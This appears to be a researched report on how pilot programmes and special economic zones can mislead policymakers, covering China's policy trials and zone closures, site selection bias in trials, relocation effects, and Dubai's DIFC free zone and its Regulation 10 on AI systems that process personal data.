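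When a new local leader took over during a trial and had much stronger career incentives than the old one (by one standard deviation), the policy's chance of going national rose by 7.1 percentage points. Changes of leader before the trial had no similar effect. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on land, because the party chooses where to send its ambitious officials and may send them to places whose trials it already favours. Both results could also have arisen without Beijing being fooled, if richer or more ambitious local governments lobbied harder for their policies. In either case, something other than the policy's merits influenced the decision.

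The effects of these policies on local economic growth were 74 per cent smaller after roll-out than during the trials. The fall from 6 points to 2 in the retraining example is 67 per cent, so an error of that size is plausible. But the 74 per cent is a rough estimate. When Wang and Yang accounted for site selection and career incentives, the figure rose to 85 per cent, although removing two causes of a shortfall would normally make it smaller. Their evidence that the shortfall was uneven is easier to interpret. Counties that resembled the pilot sites gained more from the national policy than other counties did.

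Early results from one Chinese reform could have misled the government because the first counties to take part were much richer than the others. From 2003, China let some counties deal directly with their province on budgets, bypassing the prefecture in between. By 2007, the counties joining were much poorer. The reform helped growth in the richer counties and harmed it in the poorer ones, and Wang and Yang calculate that a national roll-out would have had a net effect of about zero. If China had stopped after two years, it would have seen growth improve in most of the participating counties. It continued for about a decade, reached more than 1,100 counties and did not extend the reform to the whole country.

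The study does not show that China would have done better without trials because, as Wang and Yang point out, they never compared the trials with adopting policies nationally without testing them. In this case, a long, untidy series of trials may have prevented a mistake. Their data also leave out local experiments that the central government never took up, so they can't show how many good ideas it overlooked.

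### A single policy or a bundle

Most of the 633 trials concerned one policy, or a few closely related ones, such as carbon trading or separate business permits and licences. Wang and Yang distinguish these trials from experimental zones such as Shenzhen and Shanghai's Pudong, which were meant to explore a bundle of development policies. Their database does include trials of individual policies inside such zones.

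When a pilot changes several rules at once, the formula applies only to their combined effect, so even typical sites would not show what any one rule contributed. Unusual sites make this worse, because prosperity may increase the effect of one rule and reduce the effect of another. For example, fast permits may matter a great deal in a crowded, rich city, while a tax cut may matter more in a place that investors would otherwise ignore.

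A bundle is still worth testing if a government intends to adopt all of it. But a zone's most attractive feature is often a privilege that the government cannot extend to everyone, such as cheap land or a minister's personal attention. In the formula, that privilege belongs with official effort, which also disappears at roll-out.

### Energy reports and nudges

Pilot sites can also be unusual for reasons other than politics. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied Opower, an American company that mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save energy. Electricity companies ran the programme as randomised trials, 111 of them by February 2013, covering 8.6 million households. Because the households that received reports were chosen at random, the estimates for individual sites were about as reliable as social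 science can make them.

Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites, with over half a million households, to predict the savings at the next 101. He adjusted for characteristics such as income, education and the age of the house, but the predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of electricity use. That is a large error for a programme that, according to press reports, saved around 2 per cent. On a national scale, the error would be worth between $560 million and $920 million of electricity.

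Several ordinary decisions produced this result. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more eager to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many utilities began with households that used a lot of electricity and so had more to save. Profit-making utilities tended to join later, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they were less engaged with the company. An even earlier academic study delivered similar comparisons by hand to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. It found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

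The early results were too good, but that didn't require anyone to cheat. Ten sites, a large sample and a list of adjustments weren't enough to correct them, because some of the relevant differences between places did not appear in the data. Allcott still rejects the conclusion that randomised trials are a waste of effort, because results from trials at other sites were a better guide than non-experimental estimates from the site in question.

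Skill can distort results, as effort can. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience and low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. Later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, and for some patients there, drugs might have been the better choice. A zone that tests AI diagnosis in its best hospital could repeat this mistake, because the doctors there may be unusually good at noticing when the software is wrong.

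A programme can look weaker at scale for reasons other than unusual pilot sites. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared two sets of trials of nudges, which are small changes in how people receive information or choices, such as a reminder letter. In studies from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two large American government units, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. About 70 per cent of the difference came from selective publication. Journals were more likely to print studies with impressive results, and small studies produced more flukes. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges.

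Selective publication could also distort the retraining scheme's results. Suppose 20 average districts each try it on a few dozen people. The true effect is 2 points everywhere, but with so few people the estimates vary widely. If only districts that find at least 6 points announce their results, the published average will be at least 6, even though no district was richer or worked harder than the others. The same error can occur with zones, since successful ones attract delegations and failed ones may attract no attention.

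### Evidence of smaller distortions

American states offer a contrast with China. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020 and counted a state as an innovator if it adopted a policy in the first year any state did. Larger and richer states were no more likely to innovate than others. California ranked first, but Connecticut, a small state, was also near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. The only economic or demographic trait that predicted innovation was the share of people living in cities.

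If the first states to try a policy are about as rich as the others, the prosperity gap is close to zero, so prosperity causes little error even if b is large. One likely reason for the contrast with China is that no American ministry chooses which state goes first, and a governor's next job doesn't depend on a superior's verdict on the trial. DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the policies worked, so their evidence covers only where policies start.

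Politics also affects which places adopt a policy first. Since 1990, states that vote Republican have been more likely to introduce laws that other Republican states later adopt, and the same is true of Democratic states. Since 2000, shared party control has become the best predictor of whether one state copies another. For example, it was mainly Democratic states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, even though a larger share of people in Republican states stood to benefit and the federal government paid nearly all the cost. A study of the early adopters would mostly describe places whose governments wanted the policy to succeed. The same could easily happen with AI rules if one party came to favour strict liability and the other opposed it.

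Other favourable evidence comes from development economics. According to Wang and Yang, Michael Gechter and Rachael Meager (2021) found limited site selection bias in trials of microcredit and of cash payments to poor families. Two research networks, the Jameel Poverty Action Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action, had started these trials. This result is compatible with Allcott's finding that lenders taking part in randomised trials differed from other microfinance lenders on six of the eight characteristics he examined. They were older and larger, for instance, and made smaller loans. A difference between sites causes an error only if it changes the policy's effect, and Allcott's comparison of lenders did not test whether it did.

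These studies suggest that bias is worst when the people who choose the site benefit from a good result. Zones look more like the Chinese trials than like American state laws in this respect, because the government or developer that picks the location usually has money or a reputation at stake. It also often picks a place because the economic prospects are good. A zone's results are therefore unlikely to be typical, though this doesn't prove that any particular zone's results are inflated.

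### When an unusual site does no harm

An unusual site is harmless if the policy will only ever apply to similar places. If the government in the example planned to offer its AI tutor only in rich districts, the 3 points that came from prosperity would be part of the benefit. The correct forecast would be 5 points, and only the gain from extra effort would be misleading. This justification mostly doesn't apply to China's trials. Wang and Yang found a stronger bias in market supervision, where national rules tend to be uniform, than in agriculture, where the government can more easily adapt a policy to each region.

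Starting in favourable places can also be a good way to run a programme. Allcott notes that an organisation that can serve only a few places at first, or is unsure whether its programme works, gets the most for its money by beginning where people respond best. But multiplying those early results by the country's population gives a poor forecast of the programme's national effect.

A government can choose a difficult site on purpose, to get a cautious estimate instead of an inflated one. Suppose it tries the AI tutor in a district where incomes are 10 per cent below the average and officials make no special effort. The formula gives a predicted gain of 1 point. If the pilot produces that gain, the government can reasonably expect at least as much in an average district. This works only if the government is right about which sites are difficult. A poor district with no retraining might gain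 more from the tutor than a rich one that already has good colleges. In that case b would be negative and the poor district would be the easy site.

Choosing sites deliberately can work better or worse than choosing them at random. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used data on mobile money in South Asia to compare sites chosen with an economic model of how effects vary against random sites and sites with the largest expected effects. Both alternatives led to much worse policy decisions than the model's choices. But in one test in *AExGym* (2024), a collection of benchmarks for methods of running experiments, a standard method for choosing the most informative sites did worse than random choice. The test was to predict whether a programme's effect would be positive or negative at sites nobody had measured. These results suggest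 that deliberate choice helps when the chooser understands why effects differ, and can otherwise do worse than random choice.

The choice of place matters least when a pilot tests only whether a rule can work at all. Shenzhen's first land lease was a test of this kind, and its unusual location did not make the result wrong. A favourable site is best for such a test, because failure there is hard to blame on the site. Suppose a rich city with helpful officials requires every business that uses AI agents to insure against the losses those agents cause, and no insurer will sell a policy. Other cities would then have little reason to expect a better result. If insurers do sell policies, the rule is workable, but the price in that city would be a poor guide to what a business in a struggling town would have to pay.

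## What does free movement in and out do to a test?

Even if a government chooses a typical district for a pilot, the district can become unusual because people and firms move in and out once the rules change. Advocates of charter cities think this freedom to move provides information about the rules, but it can also make a rule look better or worse than it is.

### The case for exit

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) makes the classic argument that people reveal what they want by moving. Governments struggle to find out how much people value public goods such as parks and policing, because anyone who expects to be taxed according to their answer has a reason to understate their interest and let others pay. The economist Charles Tiebout argued that people show their real preferences when they choose where to live. A family that moves to a suburb with high taxes and good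 schools shows that it thinks the schools are worth the taxes.

In one of Charles Tiebout's examples, lifeguards across the country win higher wages, so taxes rise in every town with a beach. Residents who rarely swim have to decide whether a lower tax bill elsewhere is worth the cost of moving. If enough of them leave, the country will have fewer lifeguards without anyone having voted on it.

Later economists took the comparison with markets further. In the version given in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*, local officials who waste money lose residents until they are out of business, and new jurisdictions form to serve tastes that the old ones neglected. The case for charter cities extends this argument from services to laws. Lutter's landowner, for example, keeps the courts fair for fear of scaring off investors. On this view, if many people leave after a new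 rule takes effect, their departure is evidence against the rule, and it also lets them escape the rule's consequences.

*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of over 500 households to argue that a small group of well-informed people who shop around can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everybody. This is plausible only where a government has to treat all its residents alike, and a zone's operator may not have to.

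In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called departure "exit" and complaint "voice", and showed that exit can undermine voice. In Nigeria's railways and public schools, two of his examples, the customers who cared most about quality and would have complained the loudest left instead, and their departure did not force any improvement. A zone could lose information in the same way. Officials can see from a count of departures that something may be wrong, but not what it is, and the residents best able to explain it may be the first to go.

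Sorting also changes the balance of opinion among the residents who remain. Suppose 600 of a zone's 1,000 residents like its shorter working week and 400 dislike it. If 300 of the critics leave, approval rises from 60 to 86 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Tiebout's assumptions in a zone

Tiebout set out seven assumptions, and a zone satisfies few of them.

| Tiebout's assumption | In a zone |
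|---|---|
| People move freely to the place that best suits their fixed preferences | Moving costs money, and the host state or developer may restrict entry |
| They know each community's taxes and services | Nobody yet knows how an untried rule will work |
| They have many communities to choose from | They may have only one zone and the rest of the country |
| Jobs do not limit their choice; everyone might live on dividends | Many people come for work |
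| One community's services neither help nor harm another | Firms, workers and harms cross the boundary |
| Each set of services has an ideal population, because something such as land is in fixed supply | This roughly holds, since the zone has a boundary |
| Communities below that size seek residents, and those above it discourage them | A developer may care more about who comes than how many |

Tiebout's assumption that people know what they are choosing causes the most trouble for a pilot. His families can inspect the schools and beaches they choose between, but a pilot is run to find out something nobody knows yet. People who move to a zone with a new liability rule for AI agents are guessing how it will work, and few of them will see a serious claim go to court before they have to decide whether to stay.

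Departures are also hard to interpret when people have few zones to choose from. Someone who leaves a zone gives up its rents, jobs and laws all at once, so a researcher studying a single zone can mostly only guess which rule drove people away. A researcher might work it out by comparing hundreds of zones that differed in many ways.

Tiebout's assumption that residents live on dividends was his least realistic in 1956, but it may become more realistic. A zone that paid each resident an income from automated production would free some of them from the need to live near a job. They would be more like Tiebout's imaginary residents, and more likely to move in response to the payment itself.

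Tiebout acknowledged some of these limits. He noted that the cost of moving makes the result less efficient, and that a town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour neglects law enforcement. Where these effects on neighbours are large enough, he thought some form of joint government might be justified.

Tiebout also set redistribution aside. In his model, people pay for services they use themselves, and he treated taxation according to ability to pay as a separate issue. So even if all seven assumptions held, his argument would not make a zone a fair test of a tax on AI companies that funds other people's incomes. A company gets little in return for such a tax and can avoid it by moving next door. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, calls Tiebout's article arguably the central intellectual foundation of the case for tax competition,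 but a model that leaves out redistribution can give that case only limited support.

### A shrinking payment and an inflated jobs figure

Suppose a zone has 100,000 residents and US$10 billion of automated output a year. A tax of 2 per cent raises US$200 million, enough to pay each resident US$2,000. Firms that produce a fifth of the output then move to the next district, and 10,000 people move in to collect the payment:

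payment = (2% × US$8 billion) ÷ 110,000 residents ≈ US$1,450

Most of the fall in the payment comes from firms leaving, which would reduce it to US$1,600 even if nobody moved in. To restore the payment to US$2,000, the zone would have to raise the tax to 2.75 per cent, which would give the remaining firms more reason to leave.

A national scheme might lose far less. If 2 per cent of the taxed output went abroad and no new claimants arrived, the payment would be US$1,960. The zone's results would therefore make a workable policy look like a failure. They would also exaggerate the harm to the economy, because the firms that left would still be producing nearby. Trials of cash payments can avoid the influx of claimants by paying only people who already lived in the area, but this doesn't stop taxpayers from leaving.

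Movement can also make a rule look more effective than it is. Suppose a low-tax zone reports 1,000 new jobs, of which 700 moved from elsewhere in the country. The country has gained only 300. If the tax break costs US$6 million a year, the government pays US$20,000 a year for each additional job, although dividing by all 1,000 jobs gives US$6,000. A national roll-out could not repeat the zone's gain of the other 700, because moving jobs within the country does not add to the national total.

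A comparison group may make this error worse. If all 700 jobs came from the neighbouring district and officials use that district for comparison, they will subtract its loss of 700 from the zone's gain of 1,000. The apparent effect is then 1,700 jobs, more than five times the true national gain of 300.

The comparison can also understate a zone's benefit when the zone helps its neighbours. *Three's a crowd* (2026) studies this problem in Campania, a region of southern Italy where a zone covers 37 of 550 municipalities and favours certain industries. Comparing those industries with others in the same towns could subtract part of the zone's benefit from the estimate, because builders, hauliers and waste companies may also gain work from the zone's investors. In nearby Apulia, another zone did bring growth to logistics and transport firms that were excluded from its direct benefits.

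### What happened when China closed its zones

China closed 4,813 zones between the end of 2003 and June 2004, after a rush to build them had caused conflicts over land. This gave researchers an unusual chance to measure the effect of zone status. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Misallocation*, treated the closures as a natural experiment, an event that changes a policy for some firms and not others without the researchers arranging it. Firms normally choose whether to be in a zone, which creates a selection effect, but these firms had no say in the closures.

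Officials had published no usable list of the closed zones, so the researchers searched the addresses in a national survey of industrial firms for 17 keywords, such as the Chinese terms for "high-tech" and "export processing". They compared firms that lost zone status with firms that kept it. Productivity in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2003. Afterwards, the firms that lost zone status were 6.5 per cent less productive than they would otherwise have been. The loss was 9.62 per cent within 500 kilometres of Shanghai, Tianjin or Hong Kong, while closures farther away had no significant effect.

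The roads and power lines stayed in place, so the loss probably came from the zones' other advantages. Average subsidies fell by about 9.5 per cent, although they had been small compared with the firms' output. The researchers could not observe discounts on land or the quality of government services. They found that firms cut output by more than they cut workers and equipment, so the firms lost some of the savings that come with size.

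This design separates the zone's effect from the choice of firms well, but it doesn't measure relocation. Chen and colleagues left out firms that changed address between 2003 and 2004, and those firms may have cared most about zone privileges. Nearly half of the firms that lost zone status when zones closed were back in a zone by 2006, perhaps because local governments had started to expand their zones again.

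One of the paper's secondary results does bear on relocation. Where more firms in a county and industry lost zone status, the number of firms outside zones rose, as did their total employment and assets. We would expect this if the zones had been drawing business away from their surroundings. But the paper does not make clear whether these totals include the former zone firms. If they do, some of the growth comes only from reclassifying those firms.

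The result seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that existing firms barely improved when their village became part of a zone. Sorting could explain the difference. Many firms in the closed zones had presumably gone there for the privileges and had a lot to lose. Firms in a village that later became a zone had chosen the place for other reasons. If so, neither estimate shows how the same rules would affect a typical Chinese firm.

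Lu and colleagues found small gains in villages near the new zones, but a newer method gives less favourable results for zones from the same period. *Difference-in-Differences under Local Dependence on Networks* (2026) applies this method to village data for 2004 and 2008 and finds that the usual estimates are substantially larger than those that allow for spillovers. But the data lack the villages' coordinates, so the method treats villages in the same county as neighbours when they have similar characteristics, which is a poor substitute for distance when testing whether firms moved only a short way.

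### Relocation and spillover in other countries

Relocation is easiest to find where a programme covers small areas that are close to similar ones. *Place-Based Policies for Neighborhood Improvement* (2025) cites research by Hanson and Rohlin on America's Empowerment Zones, which gave tax credits to employers in poor neighbourhoods. Businesses moved in from just outside the boundary to get the credits. *Endogenous Selection and Spillovers* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed for a later American programme, Opportunity Zones, which rewards investors rather than employers. Investment in one neighbourhood could either raise demand for building in the next or take money away from it.

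A British programme for businesses in deprived areas produced a worse result. Einiö and Overman (2020), in *The effects of supporting local business*, compared places just above and just below the deprivation cutoff for support. They detected no overall gain in employment in the supported areas, but nearby areas lost jobs equivalent to around 10 per cent of local employment. According to What Works Growth, which reviews evidence on local economic policy, an earlier version of the study found gains inside the supported areas that disappeared when the money stopped. That version also found no effect on local unemployment, which suggests that any extra jobs went to people who lived elsewhere.

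Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, made a similar assumption about freeports, which are zones with tax breaks around ports. In 2021 it expected them mainly to change "the location rather than the volume of economic activity", as The London Economic reported. The government has replied that it limits relief from employers' payroll tax to new employees and gives priority to foreign investment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Transparency and Review of the free zones and ports impacts*. It also cites a projection by the consultancy Arup of around 60,000 net new jobs. But a firm's new employee may have left a similar job in the next town, and Arup's projection doesn't show how many jobs the freeports have actually added.

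*Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025) studied municipalities in Puerto Rico where an industry suddenly grew and stayed large, with or without a subsidy. These municipalities gained a great deal, but the same industry shrank in neighbouring ones. The net effect on the region was modest and too uncertain to estimate precisely. Officials who visited only the municipalities that gained would have missed the losses nearby and formed a very different impression of the overall effect.

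In Vietnam, a zone's effect on a firm can depend on how far away the firm is and whether it is foreign or domestic. *The Uneven Impact of Industrial Zones on Formal Job Creation in Vietnam* (McCaig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a new zone adds 2,000 formal jobs within seven years, but a handful of zones account for nearly all of the gain. It also finds that domestic firms do worse near a zone and better farther away. *The Role of Special Economic Zones in Shaping Viet Nam's Local Business Environment* (Nilsson Hakkala, 2026) found that provinces with more zone coverage gained foreign firms, while their domestic private firms declined in number and revenue. Firms inside zones seem to benefit, though. *Special Economic Zones and Firm Performance* (Nguyen, Mau and Treibich, 2024) used cancelled zones as the comparison group and found that firms' results improved significantly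 after they entered a zone.

A worker who changes jobs may still gain. Tafese, Lay and Tran (2025) found that the growth of Vietnam's zones moved people from family farms and self-employment into foreign-owned factories, and that wages rose. If the 700 workers in the earlier example had come from subsistence farming instead of similar jobs nearby, the country's gain would include their extra earnings, even though only 300 more people would be working.

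Investment can also be new to a state without being new to the country. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Assessing Investment Dynamics of the Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone*, studied a zone in the Malaysian state next to Singapore, which the two governments announced in October 2023 and formally set up in January 2025. Foreign investment rose by 2.60 log points more in Johor than in the most distant Malaysian states, and by 1.15 in the nearest group of other states. These would be roughly thirteenfold and threefold increases, but the exact multiples mean little because there were so many months in which a state recorded no projects. If distant states lost projects to Johor, the method would count their loss as part of Johor's gain.

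Liu and Ma found no sign of more foreign investment coming into Singapore, but Singaporean firms started many more projects in Johor. Malaysia gains from these projects, but some might otherwise have taken place in Singapore, which would make the combined gain for the two countries smaller. The measured increase also includes the months between the zone's announcement and its formal creation, when investors could respond only to the rules they expected.

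These studies disagree about how much of a zone's activity has simply moved from elsewhere, partly because they examine different kinds of places. In a rich country with many similar towns close together, a tax break can easily lead a business to move a few kilometres. A port zone in a country short of modern factories is more likely to attract a foreign firm that would otherwise have gone to another country. A government that wants to know how many of its zone's jobs are new therefore has to trace where the firms and workers came from.

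### Why permissive rules look better in a small zone

Suppose one zone lets software give medical advice without a doctor's approval, and another makes the software's supplier pay for every harmful error. The permissive zone may attract suppliers from across the country within months. Its officials can count the new offices right away, while any harm to patients takes longer to appear. The protective zone may lose suppliers just as quickly, and patients who avoid an injury because of its rule will probably never know it.

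If either rule applied nationally, suppliers would have to follow it or give up the country's patients. Much of the difference in investment would disappear, and the comparison would depend more on how well each rule worked. The smaller the zone, the less its results show how a rule would work nationally, because a firm can leave a small zone and keep its staff and most of its customers.

Free movement puts redistribution at an even greater disadvantage, as the shrinking payment shows, but it favors a tax cut. A government that tested both in small open zones and compared output growth would nearly always prefer the tax cut, even if the tax and payment would do more good nationally.

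Protective rules are at less of a disadvantage when the people who pay for them also want them. A hospital might prefer to buy software from a place with strict liability, and a supplier confident in its product might move there to win the hospital's trust. This is close to Tiebout's example of a family paying higher taxes for better schools. The disadvantage is greatest for rules that protect people who have no say in where the firm locates.

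Remote AI services make these distortions larger. A factory has to move its machines to leave a zone, but a company that sells legal advice by chatbot may only have to change where it is registered. Its engineers can stay in one country, its servers in another and its customers in a third. This makes regulatory arbitrage easy, so a long list of AI companies registered in a zone is weak evidence that work is done there. Data centres are harder to move, so taxing them might drive away less activity at first than taxing registered companies.

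Remote services also put much of the evidence about a rule's effects outside the zone. Suppose a company registered in a zone advises a million people, of whom 2,000 live there, and its errors seriously harm one customer in 10,000 each year. That is about 100 people a year, but only one zone resident every five years on average. The zone's own accident record would look excellent under almost any liability rule. Whether or not the zone should expose outsiders to such harm, it can't evaluate the rule without collecting reports from the places where the customers live.

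### When movement is part of the answer

Firms' movement in or out of a zone is useful evidence when the eventual policy would also apply to firms that can move. Few countries could tax AI companies without some risk that they would leave, so a pilot that prevented firms from leaving would give a government false confidence. If firms stay in a zone despite its tax when they could avoid it by moving a few kilometres, that is strong evidence that similar firms would tolerate the tax nationally.

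When firms leave, officials can learn more by recording where they go. In the earlier example, firms with US$2 billion of output left the zone. Suppose firms with US$0.5 billion of that output went abroad and the rest moved next door. If the zone's firms are typical and nothing else changes, a national tax would drive out between 5 and 20 per cent of output. The lower figure counts only the firms that went abroad. The higher figure counts all the firms that left, because those that moved next door might also have gone abroad if no untaxed district had been available. With no new claimants, the payment would be between US$1,600 and US$1,900.

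Remote AI services would probably be near the top of that range of losses, since they can leave a country almost as easily as a zone. But a national government can tax sales according to where the customer lives, so that a company can avoid the tax only by giving up the whole country's customers. A zone of 100,000 people could try the same thing, but many companies would stop serving it.

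## What do Dubai's free zones show?

"Free zone" is the Gulf name for a special economic zone, usually one with its own regulator and company registry. Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has many of them, and most offer little beyond tax breaks, simpler customs and freedom for foreigners to own companies. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a district of banks and offices in the middle of the city, also has its own civil and commercial law and its own courts, and in 2023 it issued a binding rule on AI.

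### How the DIFC got its own law

The UAE first had to amend Article 121 of its constitution, which divides powers between the federation and the emirates. According to the DIFC Courts, the amendment allowed the federation to pass a law on financial free zones. Federal Law No. 8 of 2004 then allowed these zones to be created by federal decree in any emirate and exempted them from all federal civil and commercial laws. The DIFC could therefore write its own rules on matters such as contracts, companies, employment and insolvency. Outside the zones, the legal system combines Islamic law with principles from Egyptian law, which drew on French and Roman law, as Al Tamimi's *Corporate Structuring* explains.

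All other federal law, including criminal law, still applies. The UAE government's *Cabinet Resolution of 2007 Regarding the Executive Regulations of Federal Law* (2007) specifically mentions the laws on money laundering and terrorism. Keeping criminal law in force makes practical sense, because the centre has no border with the city around it and few foreign banks would want to deal with a financial district where money laundering was legal.

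According to the text published by the DFSA, the DIFC's financial regulator, the 2004 law also bars the DIFC's banks from taking deposits from the local market or dealing in the UAE's currency, the dirham, so the DIFC's banking rules have had little testing on ordinary local savers. The law also requires licensing standards for these banks to be no lower than those in the rest of the country.

The same limits would apply to a trial of AI rules. The DIFC could probably decide who pays under a contract when an AI agent makes a mistake, since that is civil or commercial law. But its exemption would not by itself let software prescribe medicine or cars drive themselves, because medical licensing and traffic rules fall outside civil and commercial law.

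The DIFC Courts work in English and use the common law, the legal tradition of England and many of its former colonies, in which courts follow earlier judges' decisions. Several of their judges have come from the senior courts of common-law countries. Dubai got part of what Romer wanted from a foreign guarantor, but it hired the judges itself and gave no authority to another state. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, the Abu Dhabi Global Market, later went further and applied English common law directly.

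At first the DIFC Courts heard only disputes connected with the centre. Since 2011, a Dubai law has let any parties agree in writing to use them, even if neither has an office there. Some businesses do so, which is good evidence of demand for English-language commercial courts in the region. It is weaker evidence about how the courts would serve everyone else, because their users chose them, or at least signed a contract that named them. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot has no such contract with the robot's owner. Próspera's private arbitration has the same limitation.

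### Companies and workers

The DIFC had 10,018 active companies at the end of June 2026, 30 per cent more than a year earlier, and 1,134 of them were regulated financial firms, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC records industry-leading achievements in H1 2026* (2026). At the latest count, at the end of 2025, 50,200 people worked there, up from 46,078 a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai's DIFC creates over 4,100 jobs as workforce hits 50,200 in 2025* (2026).

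The number of workers in the Dubai International Financial Centre grew by 9 per cent in 2025. The number of companies grew by 28 per cent, to 8,844, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai International Financial Centre announces landmark annual results for 2025*. The average company so shrank from about 6.7 workers to 5.7, and many of the new ones presumably have few staff or none. The centre also had 1,409 foundations in mid-2026, two-thirds more than a year earlier. These mostly exist to hold and pass on private wealth. The growing register is therefore mainly a sign that people want their assets and contracts under the centre's law.

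### Regulation 10

The DIFC's rule on AI, Regulation 10, took effect on 1 September 2023. It was among the first laws in the UAE to refer to AI, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data, so an AI agent that only orders stock would fall outside it. The rule's definitions draw on guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on draft rules from the European Union and China, according to drafting notes in DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations*.

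If a bank in the centre uses another company's AI system to assess loan applications, the bank is the "deployer", because the system operates under its authority and for its benefit. The bank has the main legal responsibility for how the system uses personal data, even if it doesn't decide those uses. The drafters compared the system to an employee whose actions an employer may be liable for.

The bank must tell applicants what the system does with their data, for what purposes and within what limits. On request, it must supply a register of how it uses such systems and evidence that the system alerts a human when it might treat someone unfairly. The system may generate new purposes for the data only within limits that people set in advance.

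Stricter conditions apply to high-risk uses, roughly those involving new technology that materially increases the risk to people's data or rights. Nobody may use a system commercially for a high-risk purpose until the DIFC's data-protection commissioner has issued certification requirements and the system meets them. Humans must define or approve all of the system's purposes, and the firm must appoint an "autonomous systems officer" to oversee it.

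Regulation 10 therefore only partly settles who should be responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. The business that uses the agent is responsible for breaches of data-protection law, but the regulation doesn't determine who pays if the agent buys the wrong goods or gives a customer bad advice.

The DIFC wrote the rule quickly but took much longer to put it into practice. The commissioner published the certification framework in September 2024, according to Waystone's *September 2024 WCS Middle East RegulatUpdate* (2024), so for the year before that, the rule's text had barred all high-risk commercial use. By November 2025 only one outside body had approval to certify systems. It was a privacy consultancy that also taught firms how to comply, in webinars with the law firm Pinsent Masons (*A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)*, 2025). Firms were still waiting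 for more guidance on high-risk systems in January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026).

Full enforcement began that month, with fines of roughly US$25,000 to US$50,000 per violation, according to *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026), an article by Noqta, a company that sells compliance reviews. No penalty under Regulation 10 appears to have become public. In 2025 the DIFC proposed amending the parent law to let people sue over misuse of their data (Dubai Media Office, *DIFC announces consultation for amendments to select DIFC legislation*, 2025), so court cases may eventually provide more information.

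In June 2026 the DIFC proposed changes to Regulation 10. Designers would have to consider safety, including physical harm, and a device such as a robot would have to deliver the required notice to users through a voice assistant or something similar. A new Regulation 11 would let the commissioner recognise certificates from outside schemes, which could spare firms from certifying the same system twice. Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026) concludes that the proposals refine the rule without changing who is responsible for what. The consultation closed on 18 July, and the changes had not yet been enacted in August.

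### Whether Regulation 10 works

Nobody appears to have evaluated Regulation 10 independently. In Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024), the DIFC described it to other regulators as an outcomes-based rule, but the DIFC also wrote the rule. The roles of rule-maker and enforcer overlap too. DIFC's *Commissioner of Data Protection* names Jacques Visser as the commissioner who enforces the law. He is also chief legal officer of the DIFC Authority, and in that role he presented the 2026 amendments and received the public's comments, according to Mid-East.info's *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026).

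*DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of DIFC firms use AI, up from 33 per cent in 2024. This suggests that the rule did not deter most firms from using AI. But businesses in many countries were adopting AI at the time, and the DIFC was not fully enforcing the rule for much of the period. A more useful test would compare DIFC banks with similar banks elsewhere in Dubai, and count complaints, unfair loan refusals and systems that firms abandoned because of the rule.

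The DIFC plans to become the world's first "AI-native" financial centre and expects this to create 25,000 jobs and US$3.5 billion in economic value. Reaching both targets would not show whether Regulation 10 had protected any loan applicants.

No other Emirati free zone seems to have a comparable binding rule on AI. The regulator of Abu Dhabi's financial centre has worked with three other authorities on guidelines for financial firms that adopt new technologies, and Regulation 10 lists those guidelines among the codes a firm may follow. Comparing the two centres could be informative, since they have similar firms and both use common law. But a firm that disliked Regulation 10 could easily move to Abu Dhabi, which is little more than an hour's drive away.

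### What reached the rest of the country

| Rule | In the free zones | In the rest of the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full foreign ownership of companies | From 1985, at Dubai's Jebel Ali port | From 2021, for most activities |
| General data-protection law | From 2004, in the DIFC | From a federal law of 2021, with large exceptions |
| English-language common-law courts | From the 2000s, in the DIFC | Not adopted, but outsiders can choose the DIFC's |
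| No tax on qualifying company profits | Still available | A standard rate of 9 per cent since 2023 |
| Special duties for AI that uses personal data | From 2023, in the DIFC | No known copy of the DIFC's rule |

Foreign ownership is the clearest case of a free-zone rule that became national law. Most companies outside the zones had to be at least 51 per cent Emirati-owned until a federal decree of 2020 removed the requirement for most activities. By then the zones had allowed full foreign ownership for 35 years, whereas Shenzhen's land leasing took seven months to become national law. Officials had plenty of evidence that full foreign ownership was workable, but much less about how it would affect the country, because its effects in the zones were hard to separate from those of tax exemptions and customs privileges. Competition with Saudi Arabia for foreign companies and the economic damage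 of the pandemic may have influenced the timing more than anything learned in the zones.

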